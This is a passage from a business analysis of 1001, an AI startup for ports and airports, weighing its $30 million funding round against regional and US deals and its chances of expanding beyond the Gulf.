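| Mean startup deal in MENA, first half of 2026 | $7.9 million | Almost 4 times as large |
| CNTXT AI's round | $60 million | Half as large |
| Humain's investment in xAI | $3 billion | 1% as large |

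Gulf investors are also funding similar ideas abroad. In August, Aramco's venture arm jointly led a $20 million seed round for Twin1 AI, a US startup that builds digital versions of office workers to preserve their expertise (Wamda's *Aramco Ventures backs Twin1 AI in $20 million seed round* (2026)). 1001 also wants to capture what experienced staff know, but at ports and airports. Twin1's seed round was more than twice the size of 1001's, so 1001's funding is less remarkable by American standards than by regional ones.

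1001 convinced investors to put in $30 million when most of the region's startups were struggling to raise money. But investors everywhere have been concentrating their money in a few AI companies, so the size of the round doesn't show that 1001's product is 15 times better than the median company's.

### Selling outside the Gulf

1001 has always planned to expand. In October 2025, Fast Company Middle East reported that regional and global growth would follow a first deployment in construction. The June release describes the Middle East as the place "where applied AI is proven in the real world", which implies that customers elsewhere will accept results from the region as proof that the technology works.

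1001 might be able to sell some of its software outside the Gulf. A container port in Kenya has the same basic problem as one in Jeddah, and many ports use the same brands of software. 1001 could also expand abroad through its Gulf customers. DP World, for example, is based in Dubai and runs terminals on several continents. If 1001 won it as a customer at home, it could install the software at a foreign terminal without persuading a new buyer.

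The sovereignty argument would be harder to make outside the Gulf. In Saudi Arabia, 1001 can present itself as the local alternative to an American supplier, but in Egypt or Germany it would be a foreign supplier too. It could still offer customers a full copy of the code and train their engineers to maintain it, but a local competitor could do the same and would be easier to trust.

Evidence from the Gulf may not fully apply elsewhere either. If AI is easier to install at new Saudi sites, as Abu-Ghazaleh argues, success at a new Saudi airport would prove little to the operator of a forty-year-old airport in Europe. 1001's work with older Gulf systems is a less exciting story within the region, but it would be more convincing abroad.

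Abu-Ghazaleh's December plan to expand across the rest of the Arab region before going global is sensible, because the company already works in Arabic and its investors have contacts across the region. But many Arab countries outside the Gulf have far less money to spend on their ports and airports. A first contract in one of them by the end of June 2027 would meet his earlier forecast of expansion within twelve months, but it would be weak evidence that a port in Rotterdam or Singapore would buy.
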